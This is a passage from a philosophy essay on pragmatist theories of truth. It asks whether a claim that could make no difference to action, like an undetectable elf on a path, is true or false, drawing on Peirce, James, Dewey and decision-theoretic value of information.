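# Pragmatic accounts of belief and truth: whether a claim that could make no difference to action is true or false

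## What the claim says, and three ways to read it

Pragmatism is a philosophical tradition that began in the United States in the 1870s. Its founders, Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey, held that people clarify an idea by tracing its practical consequences, and they applied this method to the idea of truth. They asked what difference it makes to call a statement true and how people settle whether it is, while other philosophers asked how a statement must relate to the world to be true.

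Some of their successors go further and hold that a claim is true or false only to the extent that it could help someone predict or control what happens. On this view, a claim about an invisible elf that affects nothing is neither true nor false, but a claim about an invisible tiger that bites is one or the other. This view is surprising, and it is easy to confuse with less surprising ones.

### Propositions, beliefs and truth values

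A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses and what a person believes or doubts. In the online essay *The Useful Idea of Truth*, Sally and Fred both think that a marble is in a basket. Each has a separate belief, but the proposition they believe is the same. Its truth condition is the way the world must be for it to be true, which in this case means that the marble is in the basket.

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. Peirce added that a belief sets up a habit of action. Someone who believes rain is coming is ready to pick up an umbrella, and for Peirce that readiness is the essence of the belief.

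A proposition's truth value is its status as true or false. The logician Gottlob Frege introduced the notion into philosophy in 1891, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth Values*, and he allowed exactly two truth values, the True and the False. For example, "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true, and "Caracas is the capital of Peru" is false.

Bivalence is the principle that every proposition is either true or false. If nobody has counted the coins in a jar, bivalence implies that "the number of coins is even" is already either true or false, and counting them would only reveal which.

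A meaningful proposition has a truth-value gap if it is neither true nor false. Marcos, Přenosil and Egré, in *Many-Valued Logic*, give the example "Mary has stopped smoking". Both the sentence and its denial presuppose that Mary used to smoke. If she never did, many people feel that neither is true or false. Smith (2010), in *Many-Valued Logics*, points out that one can describe such a case without inventing a third truth value, by saying that the proposition has neither of the usual two.

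McGinn disputes that description in *Bivalence and States of Affairs*, arguing that a sentence about something that does not exist may express no proposition at all. In that case, there is no proposition to lack a truth value. This distinction matters a good deal when the sentence is about something useless rather than something that does not exist.

### What makes a proposition true

The correspondence theory holds that a proposition is true when it matches the way the world is. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket is true if the marble is there, regardless of anyone's purposes or ability to detect it. A proposition that could make no difference to action is therefore true or false in the same way as any other.

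Deflationists deny that truth has an underlying nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997), they think one schema captures everything significant about truth: the proposition that p is true if and only if p. Saying "it is true that snow is white" says no more than "snow is white". The word "true" is still handy because it lets people say "everything Smith says is true" without repeating everything Smith says. The schema includes no condition about usefulness to action, so a deflationist has no ready reason to exempt useless propositions from it.

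Pragmatic theories start from what people do when they inquire, assert and act. They do not always compete with the other two. James, in *The Meaning of Truth* (1909), says that pragmatists accept truth as agreement with reality "as a matter of course", and then asks what concrete difference a belief's being true will make in anyone's life. *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates three jobs that a theory of truth might do: say what makes a statement true, supply a test for recognising true statements, or describe what speakers are doing when they call something true. It finds pragmatic theories plausible at the last two jobs and much weaker at the first. The claim about elves depends on the first job, because it is about which propositions have a truth value at all.

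### Peirce, James and Dewey

The founding text is Peirce's *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), an article for *Popular Science Monthly*. Its central rule, later famous as the pragmatic maxim, is that we get clear about a thing by considering the effects we take it to have "that might conceivably have practical bearings." Peirce concludes that "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object."

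This is a rule about meaning, and Peirce applies it to the Eucharist. He describes Catholics as holding that the bread and wine are literally flesh and blood, although they keep all the sensible qualities of wafers and wine. He answers that by "wine" we can mean only something with certain effects on the senses, so it is "senseless jargon" to grant a liquid all of those effects and still call it blood. He then says, more mildly, that Catholics and Protestants who expect the same sensible effects, "here and hereafter", are foolish to think they disagree. These two verdicts don't quite match. If the Catholic's sentence is jargon, it has no meaning, but if it expresses the same belief as the Protestant's sentence, it has a meaning and is true whenever the Protestant's is.

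Later in the article Peirce applies the maxim to reality and truth. He says the truth is the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He used "fated" to mean only that something is sure to happen, and he did not require that anyone actually reach the true opinion. Everyone might believe an error until the human race died out, and the true opinion would still be the one that some later race of inquirers would reach if they investigated far enough.

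James cared more about what ideas do for people now. In *Pragmatism* (1907) he wrote that an idea becomes true to the extent that it helps people deal successfully with the rest of their experience, and that events make it true by verifying it. In his boldest statements he equated the true with the expedient.

Dewey came to think that the word "truth" had too many unwanted associations, and he replaced it with "warranted assertibility." *Warranted Assertibility* explains that an assertion is warranted when its grounds and the reliability of the guidance it provides adequately justify it in the circumstances. Dewey reserved truth and falsity for judgments, the settled results of an inquiry. The propositions that people try out along the way may be more or less relevant, but on his account they are not yet true or false. He seems to have thought that meaning comes in degrees. Hickman, in *Propositions,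 truth values, and technology in John Dewey's theory of inquiry*, describes even tangible objects as lacking meaning to the extent that they lack conceivable practical consequences.

For Peirce, "the number in the uncounted jar is even" has a truth value so long as inquiry would settle the question. For Dewey, it has none until somebody counts, and James's talk of ideas *becoming* true suggests the same answer. Dewey's account therefore allows truth-value gaps, but it doesn't help someone who wants gaps only for useless claims. Before a mechanic tests a car's brakes, the claim that they work is, for Dewey, neither true nor false, even though the driver's life may depend on it.

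### Three theses about idle claims

Call a claim idle when its truth or falsity would change no outcome of any available action. A pragmatist might then mean any of the following:

- The meaning thesis: an idle claim has no meaning. The sentence expresses no proposition, so there is nothing there to be true or false.
- The gap thesis: an idle claim has a meaning but no truth value.
- The inquiry thesis: an idle claim is true or false like any other, but it is not worth inquiring into.

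People easily shift between these readings. Three posts on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, start from a similar idea but reach different conclusions. *This Territory Does Not Exist* defends the view, with some caveats, that beliefs which don't constrain expectation are meaningless. *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* proposes that beliefs are true to the extent that they predict what we experience. This proposal about truth does not by itself settle whether a belief that predicts nothing is false or neither true nor false. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* advises readers to "evict" a belief that yields no anticipations, which they can do without thinking the belief was meaningless.

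The argument for the inquiry thesis is simple. Suppose a passer-by has no stake in the jar of coins, and counting them would take her ten minutes. Her best course is to walk on whether the number is even or odd, so she should not bother counting, because it would use up her time and improve nothing.

But this argument depends on comparing the case in which the number is even with the case in which it is odd. That comparison is possible only if "the number is even" means something, and nothing in the reasoning suggests that the number might be neither. If the shopkeeper then offered a prize for the right answer, counting the coins would become worth ten minutes. It would be very strange to say that the prize gave the sentence its meaning, or that before the prize there was no fact about how many coins the jar held.

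To reach the stronger theses, a pragmatist needs a further premise, and the maxim would serve. If effects with conceivable practical bearings make up the whole of a conception, then a claim with no such effects is meaningless. But this argument supports only the meaning thesis. It undercuts the gap thesis, which requires a proposition that is neither true nor false, because a meaningless sentence expresses no proposition. In 1878 Peirce left little room for a gap. He thought it "unphilosophical" to suppose that a question with a clear meaning would remain unanswered if people investigated it far enough. He did come to doubt bivalence, as Marcos and colleagues note, but his reasons concerned vagueness and borderline cases.

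Another candidate premise is that truth consists in usefulness, and usefulness is not just a sign of it. Critics have pressed this distinction since James's day. A thermometer reading is a sign of fever, but a child can have a fever in a house with no thermometer. The philosopher Susan Haack, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has replied on the pragmatists' behalf that their view of meaning never allowed a sharp line between defining a concept and giving criteria for it. She may well be right about the pragmatists, but her reply is less convincing as a defence of the gap thesis, because it relies entirely on the pragmatic theory of meaning, which leads to the meaning thesis.

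The gap thesis also has a logical price. Suppose that the proposition that p is neither true nor false.

1. The proposition that p is true if and only if p. It is not true, so not-p.
2. The proposition that p is false if and only if not-p. It is not false, so not-not-p.
3. Therefore not-p and not-not-p, which is a contradiction in classical logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this argument, in terms of sentences, as a difficulty for deflationists. But rival theorists generally accept the schema in the first step too, and deny only that it is a complete account of truth. Any of them who also accept the schema for falsity have the same problem. One way out, taken by the logician JC Beall, is to keep the gaps and adopt a three-valued logic with two kinds of negation. But someone who changes logic to accommodate "Mary has stopped smoking" can at least point to a failure,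 namely that Mary never smoked. A defender of the gap thesis has to explain why being useless is a failure of the same kind, and the passer-by's ten minutes do not explain it.

### What counts as a possible difference

Peirce wrote that every distinction of meaning, however fine, consists in "a possible difference of practice". That phrase allows both very strict and very generous readings.

The first question is whose practice counts. If only the passer-by's own choices count, "the number is even" is idle for her but not for the shopkeeper who has to pay out the prize. On the gap thesis, the same proposition about the same jar would then have a truth value for him but not for her. James avoided this in *Lecture II* of *Pragmatism*, where a difference in truth has to show itself in fact and in conduct "imposed on somebody, somehow, somewhere and somewhen". That somebody can be anyone, and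 the later race of inquirers that Peirce imagines need not even be human.

"Possible" is harder to interpret. It might mean possible for a particular person with the tools she has, possible under the laws of nature, or conceivable. Peirce leaned towards a generous reading. He held that the identity of a habit depends on how it would lead someone to act in any circumstances that might occur, "no matter how improbable". He admitted that it probably makes no difference whether we call a stone on the dark ocean floor brilliant, but added that somebody may fish it up tomorrow. If "possible" is read strictly, a huge number of ordinary statements about sealed boxes and ocean floors are neither true nor false. A generous reading avoids this, but the claim then rules out so little that it is hard to see who would have objected to it. Peirce later changed his mind about tests that could have happened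 but never did.

The claim also depends on whether past differences to action count. Suppose the shopkeeper melted the coins yesterday and nobody kept a record. Last week a count would have settled whether the number was even, and someone could have bet on the answer. Suppose also that nothing anyone does from today on will depend on it. If only future differences matter, the proposition about last week's coins lost its truth value when they were melted. If past opportunities matter too, the proposition still has its truth value, as do most propositions about forgotten history.

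The truth of a proposition can have different effects from someone's belief in it. A man who thinks the jar holds an odd number of coins, and that odd numbers are unlucky, crosses the road to avoid the shop. His belief changes what he does even if the actual number has no effect on him. Similarly, a worshipper who believes in the change in the Eucharist may kneel where another does not. Such differences did not sway Peirce, who asked whether the two sides expected different sensible effects.

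### Observation and action

That brings the maxim close to verificationism, the view that a claim has no factual meaning if no possible observation bears on it. The view was made famous by the logical positivists, a school of scientifically minded philosophers active between the world wars. *The value of meaninglessness*, from Meaningness, gives their criterion that a statement is meaningless if and only if there is no way, even in principle, to find out whether it is true or false. The essay also treats "meaningless" as a third truth value alongside true and false. This wording turns the meaning thesis into the gap thesis, a change that is easy to miss.

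Verificationists test a claim by whether evidence could bear on it, which is different from testing it by whether a choice could depend on it. Suppose an astronomer finds that one distant star is slightly redder than another. The claim passes the verificationist's test, but it is hard to think of a decision that depends on it.

Still, pointing a telescope is an action, and what the astronomer sees is one of its outcomes. If every outcome counts, then any difference that somebody could observe is also a difference to action, and the star passes both tests. It fails the test by action only if "outcome" means something that someone has reason to seek or avoid. Peirce did not separate the two tests. He said that perception prompts every action and that every action aims at some sensible result, so "practical" and "sensible" effects mean much the same in his article. The tests in the three LessWrong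 posts refer to expectation or experience and leave out action.

A test of meaning also does not become a test of truth just because both involve observation. Ducasse (1941) argued that truth does not consist in verifiability in the sense that some pragmatists and positivists had claimed, though he accepted that the two are the same in another sense of "verifiability".

A claim can also matter to a person's action without making a difference to her future experience. A woman who writes a will, for example, chooses between outcomes that she will never observe. Her heirs will observe them, so claims about what becomes of the house pass the positivists' test, which counts observations by anyone. Those claims would fail a test that counted only her own future experience, even though she is deciding what becomes of the house when she signs.

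## The invisible elf and the invisible tiger

Two paths lead from a village to a well. One villager says that an elf lives on the short path. The elf gives off no light, sound, heat or smell, and people walk straight through it. No instrument or action could ever detect it. Another villager says that a tiger lives on the short path. Nobody can see the tiger either, but it mauls people who walk past.

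Both creatures are illustrations, but similar examples have been published. Wikipedia's article *John Wisdom* mentions the philosopher's "Parable of the Invisible Gardener", which is about the existence or absence of God. The LessWrong post *Belief in Belief vs Internalization* has an example closer to the tiger, a dragon that nobody can see or hear but that has already eaten other animals.

The elf and the tiger are both invisible, so invisibility doesn't distinguish them. Atoms are also invisible to the naked eye, yet they affect what people do. *Constructive Empiricism and Anti Realism* (1988) points out that scientists who use X-ray diffraction to identify an unknown chemical risk their time, energy and reputations on there being enough truth in the theory of atoms, molecules and photons. Atoms therefore belong with the tiger, because claims about them make a difference to action.

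### A definition of idleness

The difference between the two creatures can be stated in terms of probability. A proposition p is idle if, for every available action and every outcome,

P(outcome | action, p) = P(outcome | action, not-p).

The left side is the probability of the outcome if someone takes the action and p is true. The right side is its probability if she takes the same action and p is false. An "outcome" is anything anyone could notice, pleasant or not.

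If the tiger is on the short path, it is certain to maul anyone who walks there, and otherwise it can't maul them. The probability of a mauling is therefore 1 on one side of the equation and 0 on the other, so the tiger claim isn't idle. For the elf claim, the two sides are equal whatever the villagers do.

In this definition, the description of an outcome must leave out p itself. Otherwise, "she reaches the well and there is an elf" would count as an outcome that depends on the elf. This rule sets aside the separate problem of people who care about things they could never observe.

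p can be relevant to action without causing anything. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but a sailor who sees it fall has more reason to expect one, so the claim that it fell is not idle.

Whether a claim is idle also depends on what else people know. Suppose that someone tosses two fair coins out of sight and offers a prize for guessing whether they match. Learning only that the first coin landed heads doesn't help, because the chance of a match is still one half, so the formula counts "the first coin landed heads" as idle. But a player who has already seen the second coin can use that fact to win the bet. It would be absurd to say that the first coin's position has no truth value until she looks at the second. To avoid this result, the formula must count a claim as idle only if the two probabilities are equal whatever else anyone has observed. Under this stricter test, the claim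 about the elf is still idle, but the claim about the coin isn't.

### What it is worth to find out

The value of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning a fact before choosing. For an idle proposition, this value is always zero. To see why, suppose a walker gives each outcome a number for how good it would be. An action's expected value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome.

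1. If p is idle, each outcome of an action is as probable given p as given not-p. The action therefore has the same expected value in both cases.
2. Before the walker knows whether p is true, the action's expected value is an average of those two equal numbers, weighted by her credence (her degree of belief, from 0 to 1) in p and in not-p. The average of two equal numbers is the same number.
3. Learning whether p is true therefore leaves the expected value of every action unchanged, and her best action stays best.
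4. She can expect to do exactly as well if she chooses now as if she finds out first, so finding out is worth nothing to her.

The tiger is different. Suppose that the walker's credence in the tiger is 1%, and that she would lose 1000 units of money, or of anything else she values, if she were mauled, and 1 unit if she took the detour. The short path has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1000 = 10 units, so she should take the detour.

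Now suppose that a perfectly reliable guide offers to tell her whether the tiger is there. She thinks there is a 1% chance the guide will say "yes", in which case she will take the detour, which costs 1. Otherwise she will take the short path, which costs nothing. With the guide, her expected cost is 0.01, so the information is worth 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and she should be willing to pay the guide up to that amount.

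If the guide offers to tell her about the elf instead, she should pay nothing, whether her credence in the elf is 1% or 50%. With no tiger to worry about, she will take the short path whatever he says.

Idle propositions are not always the same as propositions that aren't worth learning about. Suppose the tiger is sometimes asleep, so that even when it is on the path it mauls only some of the people who pass. The walker's credence that the tiger is on the path is still 1%.

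| Chance that the tiger, if present, mauls a passer-by | Expected cost of the short path | Best choice without the guide | Value of the guide's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Detour | 0.99 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.5 | Short path | 0.49 |
| 1 in 2000 | 0.005 | Short path | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Short path | 0 |

If a tiger mauls one passer-by in 2000, a walker who takes the short path has an expected loss of 0.5, even if she knows the tiger is there. She would lose more by taking the detour, so she will take the short path whatever the guide says, and the guide's answer is worthless to her. But the claim about this tiger is not idle, because the tiger may still maul somebody. The same answer is also worth 0.004 to a neighbour who would lose only 0.1 by taking the detour.

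If a pragmatist said that only propositions worth learning about are true or false, they would have to say that the sleepy tiger's presence is a fact for the neighbour but not for the walker. Idleness is a better test for the pragmatist because it doesn't depend on how much trouble a detour would be.

### The missing premise

The calculation shows that nobody should pay to find out about the elf, but there may still be something to find out, as with the coins in the jar.

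A pragmatist needs another premise, about meaning or truth, to conclude that the elf claim is neither true nor false. One candidate is Peirce's maxim, which equates a claim's meaning with its expected effects. "There is an elf on the path" and "there is no elf on the path" lead us to expect the same effects, so on this premise they mean the same. But one is the denial of the other, and no proposition is the same as its denial. The natural way to avoid this contradiction is to say that neither sentence expresses a proposition.

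That conclusion is the meaning thesis, and it rules out the gap thesis. Marques (2003), in *Bivalence and the Challenge of Truth-value Gaps*, examines supposed gaps in light of an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. According to this argument, a problematic utterance either says nothing or cannot lack a truth value.

It is not obvious that the elf sentence has no content, though some disputes do dissolve once people compare what they expect. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Yudkowsky discusses two people who argue over whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound. They agree on what a sound recorder left beside the tree would pick up and on what a device recording anyone's brain activity would show. One uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, and the other uses it to mean hearing. In *Purpose and Pragmatism*, he adds landmines to the forest. Agreeing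 on a meaning for "sound" won't help someone who needs to know whether the falling tree will set off the mines.

The villagers' dispute about the elf differs from the dispute about the tree because they agree on what "elf" and "path" mean, and would still disagree if they replaced each word with a longer description.

Yudkowsky's example of an empty belief is also a poor match for the elf sentence. In his example, a student learns that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is "retropositional", which shows in his "alienated resublimation", and the professor can explain each term only by using the other. But anyone who knows what elves and paths are can understand the elf sentence and infer, for example, that the path isn't empty.

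Peirce could answer that familiar words sometimes add up to jargon, as he thought they did in the doctrine of the Eucharist. The sleepy tigers make this answer harder to believe. The claim that a tiger mauls one passer-by in 2000 is meaningful, and so is the claim that one mauls one in a billion. If we lower the chance to zero and remove the tiger's smell and footprints, we have something like the elf. Each step makes the tiger less dangerous, and it would be odd if the last one made the claim meaningless. We seem to understand the last claim in the same way as the others, by understanding what a tiger is and how likely this one is to hurt anybody.

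Another candidate premise is that truth is usefulness. A walker who believes in the tiger takes the detour and loses 1, while one who disbelieves in it takes the short path and loses 10 on average. Belief in the tiger is therefore more useful on average, so the premise would make "there is a tiger on the path" true even though the odds are 99 to 1 against a tiger.

A pragmatist could judge each case by how it turns out. If there is no tiger, the believer has wasted 1 on a detour, so her belief wasn't useful after all. But this calculation depends on whether there was a tiger. Belrose, who defends a version of pragmatism in *My Kind of Pragmatism*, recognizes that to decide whether a belief is useful, we need a background model of the world in which to work out its consequences. Belrose answers that we judge each belief against others that we aren't questioning now, and can question those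 later. This sensibly describes how people revise their beliefs, but it doesn't explain how a belief could be useful in avoiding tigers without there being a fact about where the tigers are.

The premise also gives the wrong result for the elf. Suppose one villager is cheered by the thought of an elf on the path. His belief is useful to him, so on this premise it is true, at least for him. But the elf claim is still idle, because he would be just as cheerful whether or not the elf existed. So someone who wants idle claims to have no truth value can't rely on the usefulness of believing them.

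In the comments on Belrose's post, a critic says there seem to be "useful lies and useless truths", and asks why truth and usefulness can't be different things. Belrose replies by imagining two agents. "Rorty", named after the pragmatist philosopher Richard Rorty, cares only about winning, while "Russell" also wants beliefs that correspond to reality. Rorty should win more on average, because Russell will sometimes give up a win for a true belief.

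The reply may be right about who wins, but it is about what to want, and it makes sense only if true beliefs and winning beliefs can differ. Belrose then more or less accepts that the two concepts can stay distinct, and describes the number of hairs on one's arm as a truth that is probably not interesting, which is the inquiry thesis. If a useless count of hairs can be true, uselessness alone can't stop the elf claim from being true or false.

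A third candidate is success semantics, the view that a belief's truth condition is whatever makes the actions based on it succeed. No action succeeds or fails because of the elf, so on this view the elf belief has no truth condition of its own. The view therefore seems to lead back to the meaning thesis.

Pragmatists can connect truth with action without any of these premises. Misak (2026) argues that we have many practices for securing truth but only one concept of objective truth, and that this concept has a central place among our concepts of belief and action. Such a connection can hold for a concept as a whole without holding for every case. For example, nobody could explain what money is without mentioning buying and selling, but a banknote lost forever under the floorboards is still money. Similarly, beings who never acted might have no use for the concept of truth, but there could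 still be truths on which no action depends.

### Perhaps there is simply no elf

Most people in the village wouldn't consider truth-value gaps. They would say that there is no elf, and they could argue that someone could invent an equally undetectable gnome or ghost with just as much support.

Suppose a thousand villagers each claim that exactly one undetectable being lives on the path, and each names a different being, so at most one villager is right. If nothing favours any claim over the others, nobody can consistently give any one claim a credence above 1 in 1000. The villagers could keep inventing beings, so the limit can be as low as anyone likes.

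This argument shows that each claim is improbable, which is weaker than showing that it is false. Each claim that a shuffled pack of cards is in a particular order has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67, but one of those claims is true. The argument also does not count against the claim that there is *some* undetectable being on the path, which would be true if any one of the thousand villagers were right. To reject that claim too, the villagers need a general preference for simpler accounts of the world, with fewer kinds of beings in them.

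A pragmatist may ask what difference the low credence makes. Because the elf claim is idle, no observation could raise or lower the villagers' credence in it. They couldn't express that credence in a bet either, because nobody could settle the bet. *Constructive Empiricism and Anti Realism* makes the related complaint that recommending agnosticism about the unobservable parts of a scientific theory is idle if agnostics and believers behave in the same way. By that reasoning, it makes no difference whether a villager believes in the elf, disbelieves in it or has no opinion.

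The villagers have a good answer. They already need their preference for simplicity to deal with tigers, because someone who took every imaginable predator seriously would never leave the house. When they apply the same preference to the elf, they get a low credence that it exists. To exempt the elf, they would need an extra rule that would never be useful to them.

Ordinary speech also seems to support the villagers. The blog post *The Appeal of Absurd Theories of Truth* suggests handling disputes about the word "true" by finding examples where rival theories predict that ordinary speakers will say different things. The elf is a good example, because if one villager says that there is an elf and another says that there isn't, the gap thesis implies that neither has said anything true. Most speakers would probably say that one of them is right, even if nobody will ever know which. This is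 evidence about the English word, so it wouldn't trouble a pragmatist who wants to replace the ordinary concept of truth with a better one.

Anyone who gives the elf claim a low credence assumes that it has a truth value. A credence of 1 in 1000 that there is an elf goes with a credence of 999 in 1000 that there is no elf. If the claim were certain to fall into a gap, and so be neither true nor false, the right credence would be zero both that it is true and that it is false. The villagers who say "there is no elf" therefore disagree with the gap thesis, even though neither side would do anything differently on the way to the well.

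### The dragon in the garage

The claim about the elf was idle from the start, but a claim can also become idle during an argument, one excuse at a time. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Belief* retells a parable by the astronomer Carl Sagan, in which a man says there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. They could still check for it, since an invisible dragon might breathe heavily or leave footprints. They offer to listen for its breathing, and he says it is inaudible. They propose to measure the carbon dioxide in the air, and he says it doesn't breathe. Finally, they suggest throwing flour into the air to reveal its outline, and he says flour passes through it.

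Each excuse makes one more test outcome equally probable whether or not the dragon exists. When the visitors run out of tests, the claim that there is a dragon can no longer make a difference to action.

The man has changed his claim, though he may feel that he has defended the same one throughout. An ordinary dragon would be visible when the door opened, so the claim that he has an ordinary dragon is false. He ends up claiming to have a dragon that is invisible, inaudible and permeable to flour, and that doesn't breathe. No test has ruled this dragon out, but each excuse either lowers the claim's probability or leaves it the same, because a dragon with all of these properties can't be more probable than a dragon with just one of them.

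Yudkowsky is more interested in what the man believes. The man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so he must have an accurate model of a garage with no dragon in it. Yudkowsky draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of "belief in belief". People who find it hard to believe something may find it much easier to believe that they ought to believe it. The man might fear ridicule if he backs down, or he might like to think of himself as the dragon's discoverer. Yudkowsky doubts that the man thinks any of this in words, and suggests that he expects an empty garage and makes excuses as if he believed in the belief.

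This diagnosis fits Peirce's idea that a belief sets up a habit of action. It also fits the behaviourally demanding view of belief that Eric Schwitzgebel defends in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*. Someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectually equal and still be readier to see brilliance in a man. On this kind of view, that person doesn't fully believe what they say, or is somewhere between believing it and not believing it.

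But the test works much better for tigers than for elves. If a villager says that the tiger is on the short path and then strolls down it, his friends have good reason to doubt that he believes what he said. A man who sincerely believes in an undetectable dragon will behave in his garage just like someone who believes it is empty. He will open the door calmly and correctly predict that the flour will fall to the floor. The man in the parable gives himself away because he began with a claim about a dragon and added each excuse only when somebody proposed a test. If he had described an undetectable dragon from the beginning, his predictions would not be evidence of insincerity.

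A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Belief* asks whether a low-probability event will look like the invisible dragon before it happens. It may well, to people who go only by what has happened so far. Suppose a tiger has a 1% chance of visiting the path each day. There is a 37% chance that it won't visit in a hundred days, and someone who walks to the well every day might conclude that the tiger is another elf. But the formula for idleness compares what would happen with the tiger and without it, and that difference is as large on the days the tiger stays away as on the day it comes. An improbable claim can be well worth checking, as the guide's fee of 0.99 shows.

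### Does the thesis pass its own test?

If the gap thesis is itself idle, it is in trouble. Whichever action a villager takes, she seems to face the same outcomes whether the thesis is true or false. The tiger mauls people in either case, and instruments fail to register the elf in either case. If that is right, the argument against the thesis is short:

1. If the gap thesis is true, no idle proposition is true.
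2. The gap thesis is an idle proposition.
3. So if the gap thesis is true, it is not true.
4. So the gap thesis is not true.

Defenders of the thesis could accept this and say that it, like the elf claim, is neither true nor false. But then they would be asserting something they admit isn't true.

A better reply is to reject the second step, on the grounds that the thesis guides inquiry. People who accept it stop arguing about elves and spend their time on tigers. This effect is real, but it comes from *believing* the thesis, as the villager's good cheer came from believing in the elf. They would save just as much time if the thesis were false. They also don't need to accept it to save that time, because the value of information about the elf is too low to justify investigating it.

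Pragmatists could also offer the thesis as a rule for using the word "true" rather than as a description, to be judged by how well it serves the people who adopt it. Belrose treats the advice to care only about winning in a similar way. When the critic asks what "should" means in that advice, Belrose answers, "I personally approve of people solely caring about instrumental rationality", that is, about achieving their goals. The critic grants that pragmatic arguments may be no more circular than others, because "it takes an epistemology to decide an epistemology."

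Treating the thesis as a rule avoids the objection, since a rule doesn't have to be true. But a rule can't show that people who call the elf claim false are mistaken. They have only declined to adopt the rule, and they can ask what they would gain from it, since they already ignore elves and would have to give up either classical logic or the schema that "it is false that there is an elf" holds if and only if there is no elf.

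Defenders who want the thesis to be true could present it as a claim about what English speakers already mean by "true". The thesis would then no longer be idle, because it would predict what people say about cases like the elf. But speakers who say that one of the two villagers must be right would be evidence against it.

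## Peirce's diamond that was never scratched

A claim more often makes no difference because nobody happened to check it than because, as with the elf, nobody could have. Peirce raised this problem himself in 1878, straight after stating the pragmatic maxim. To call a thing hard, he wrote, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. He then imagined a diamond that crystallises inside a cushion of soft cotton and stays there until it burns up, and asked whether it was hard, given that nothing ever pressed on it.

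### The answer of 1878

Peirce asked whether it would be false to say that this diamond was soft, and answered that it wouldn't. In his view there is "absolutely no difference" between a hard thing and a soft thing until someone tests them. He thought we could even say that every hard body is perfectly soft until something touches it, and that its hardness then rises with the pressure. He called this way of talking "exceedingly maladroit", but said it would not misdescribe any fact.

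The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains this answer by the diamond's destruction. Since the diamond is gone, no evidence can ever contradict a belief about its hardness, so people may believe what they like. Peirce himself gave a broader reason, that what would occur in circumstances that never arise "is not a question of fact", but only of how to arrange the facts most clearly.

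Peirce illustrated this with a man who is ashamed of something he has done and asks whether he could have resisted the temptation. If the point is to show that he deserves blame, it is true that he would have done otherwise had he willed to. If the point is to explain how temptation works, it is equally true that he would have given in to a strong enough temptation once he had let it affect him, however hard he struggled. Peirce saw no objection to accepting both claims, because the man did not resist, and contradictory results may follow from a false supposition.

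The same reasoning creates a problem for the diamond. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Nobody ever presses the diamond, so "if anyone presses it, it stays unscratched" and "if anyone presses it, it gets scratched" are both true. If the first is what "hard" means and the second is what "soft" means, then the diamond was both hard and soft, and so was any butter that melted before anyone touched it.

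Peirce's answer doesn't match any of the three theses about idle claims. He said that we may call the diamond soft without error, much as he said that Catholics and Protestants who expect the same effects from the wine do not really disagree. He did not call "the diamond was soft" meaningless, or say that it was neither true nor false. To get a truth-value gap, someone would have to add that neither description is true when the facts support neither, which Peirce did not do.

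### The answer of 1905

*What Pragmatism Is* (Peirce, 1905) began a series of three papers in *The Monist* that restated Peirce's doctrine. He now called it "pragmaticism", a name he thought ugly enough that no one else would take it. The second paper, *Issues of Pragmaticism*, returns to the diamond. Gary Richmond quotes the passage in a 2014 exchange with Phyllis Chiasson on Peirce-L, a mailing list about Peirce's work. Peirce recalls having said that whether the diamond had been hard would be merely a question of nomenclature. He still thinks this is true, "except for the abominable falsehood in the word MERELY". He says that to name things is to classify them, and that a classification is true or false.

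Peirce's summary of his younger self is fair. His 1878 discussion of the diamond does not use the word "merely", but it does say that such questions concern "only" the arrangement of facts. In another passage from 1905, which Richmond also quotes, Peirce says more bluntly that he had gone "too far in the direction of nominalism", and says of the diamond that "it is a real fact that it would resist pressure". By nominalism he meant any theory that does not take laws and possibilities to be real.

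Chiasson at first suggested that Peirce had clarified his earlier view rather than revised it. After reading the quotations, she thanked Richmond for information that "collapses an assumption". Her suggestion had some basis, since Peirce still granted in 1905 that the question is one of nomenclature. But he also revised his view, because in 1878 he denied that what would have happened is a question of fact, and in 1905 he affirmed it.

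Peirce began to change his mind well before 1905. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the 1870s he took "it is possible that p" to mean only that we do not know p to be false, which makes possibilities facts about what speakers know. The encyclopedia dates his belief in real possibilities, or "would-bes", to about 1896 or 1897. *Peirce's Modal Shift* (2007) agrees that he criticised the old account in 1896, but finds that he was already a realist about possibility before then. It traces the criticism to his work in set theory.

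### From "will" to "would"

The change shows in the conditionals Peirce used to spell out a concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with vinegar. On the early account, calling a liquid vinegar implies that if someone dips litmus paper into it, the paper will turn red. On the later account, it implies that if someone *were* to dip litmus paper into it, the paper *would* turn red. The second conditional can be true of a bottle of vinegar that somebody pours down the sink untested. It can be false of an untested bottle of water, because "would" conditionals do not become true just because nobody runs the test.

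The pragmatist now takes "makes a difference" to mean "would make a difference if tested", so far fewer claims are idle. A claim about the number of coins in an uncounted jar is not idle, nor is one about the condition of brakes that nobody tried before the car was scrapped. The definition of idleness used for the elf and the tiger already had this form, because it compares the outcomes of an action whether or not anyone takes it. A steel knife drawn across the diamond while it lay in the cotton would almost certainly have scratched it if it was soft, and almost certainly not if it was hard. The later Peirce adds only that this action need not still be available.

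Peirce also kept the link between the diamond's hardness and conduct. In the passage on the word "merely", he asks whether someone would have been wise to follow a plan that could succeed only if the diamond resisted a scratch. For example, a glass-cutter who had taken the stone out of the cotton and used it would have done well.

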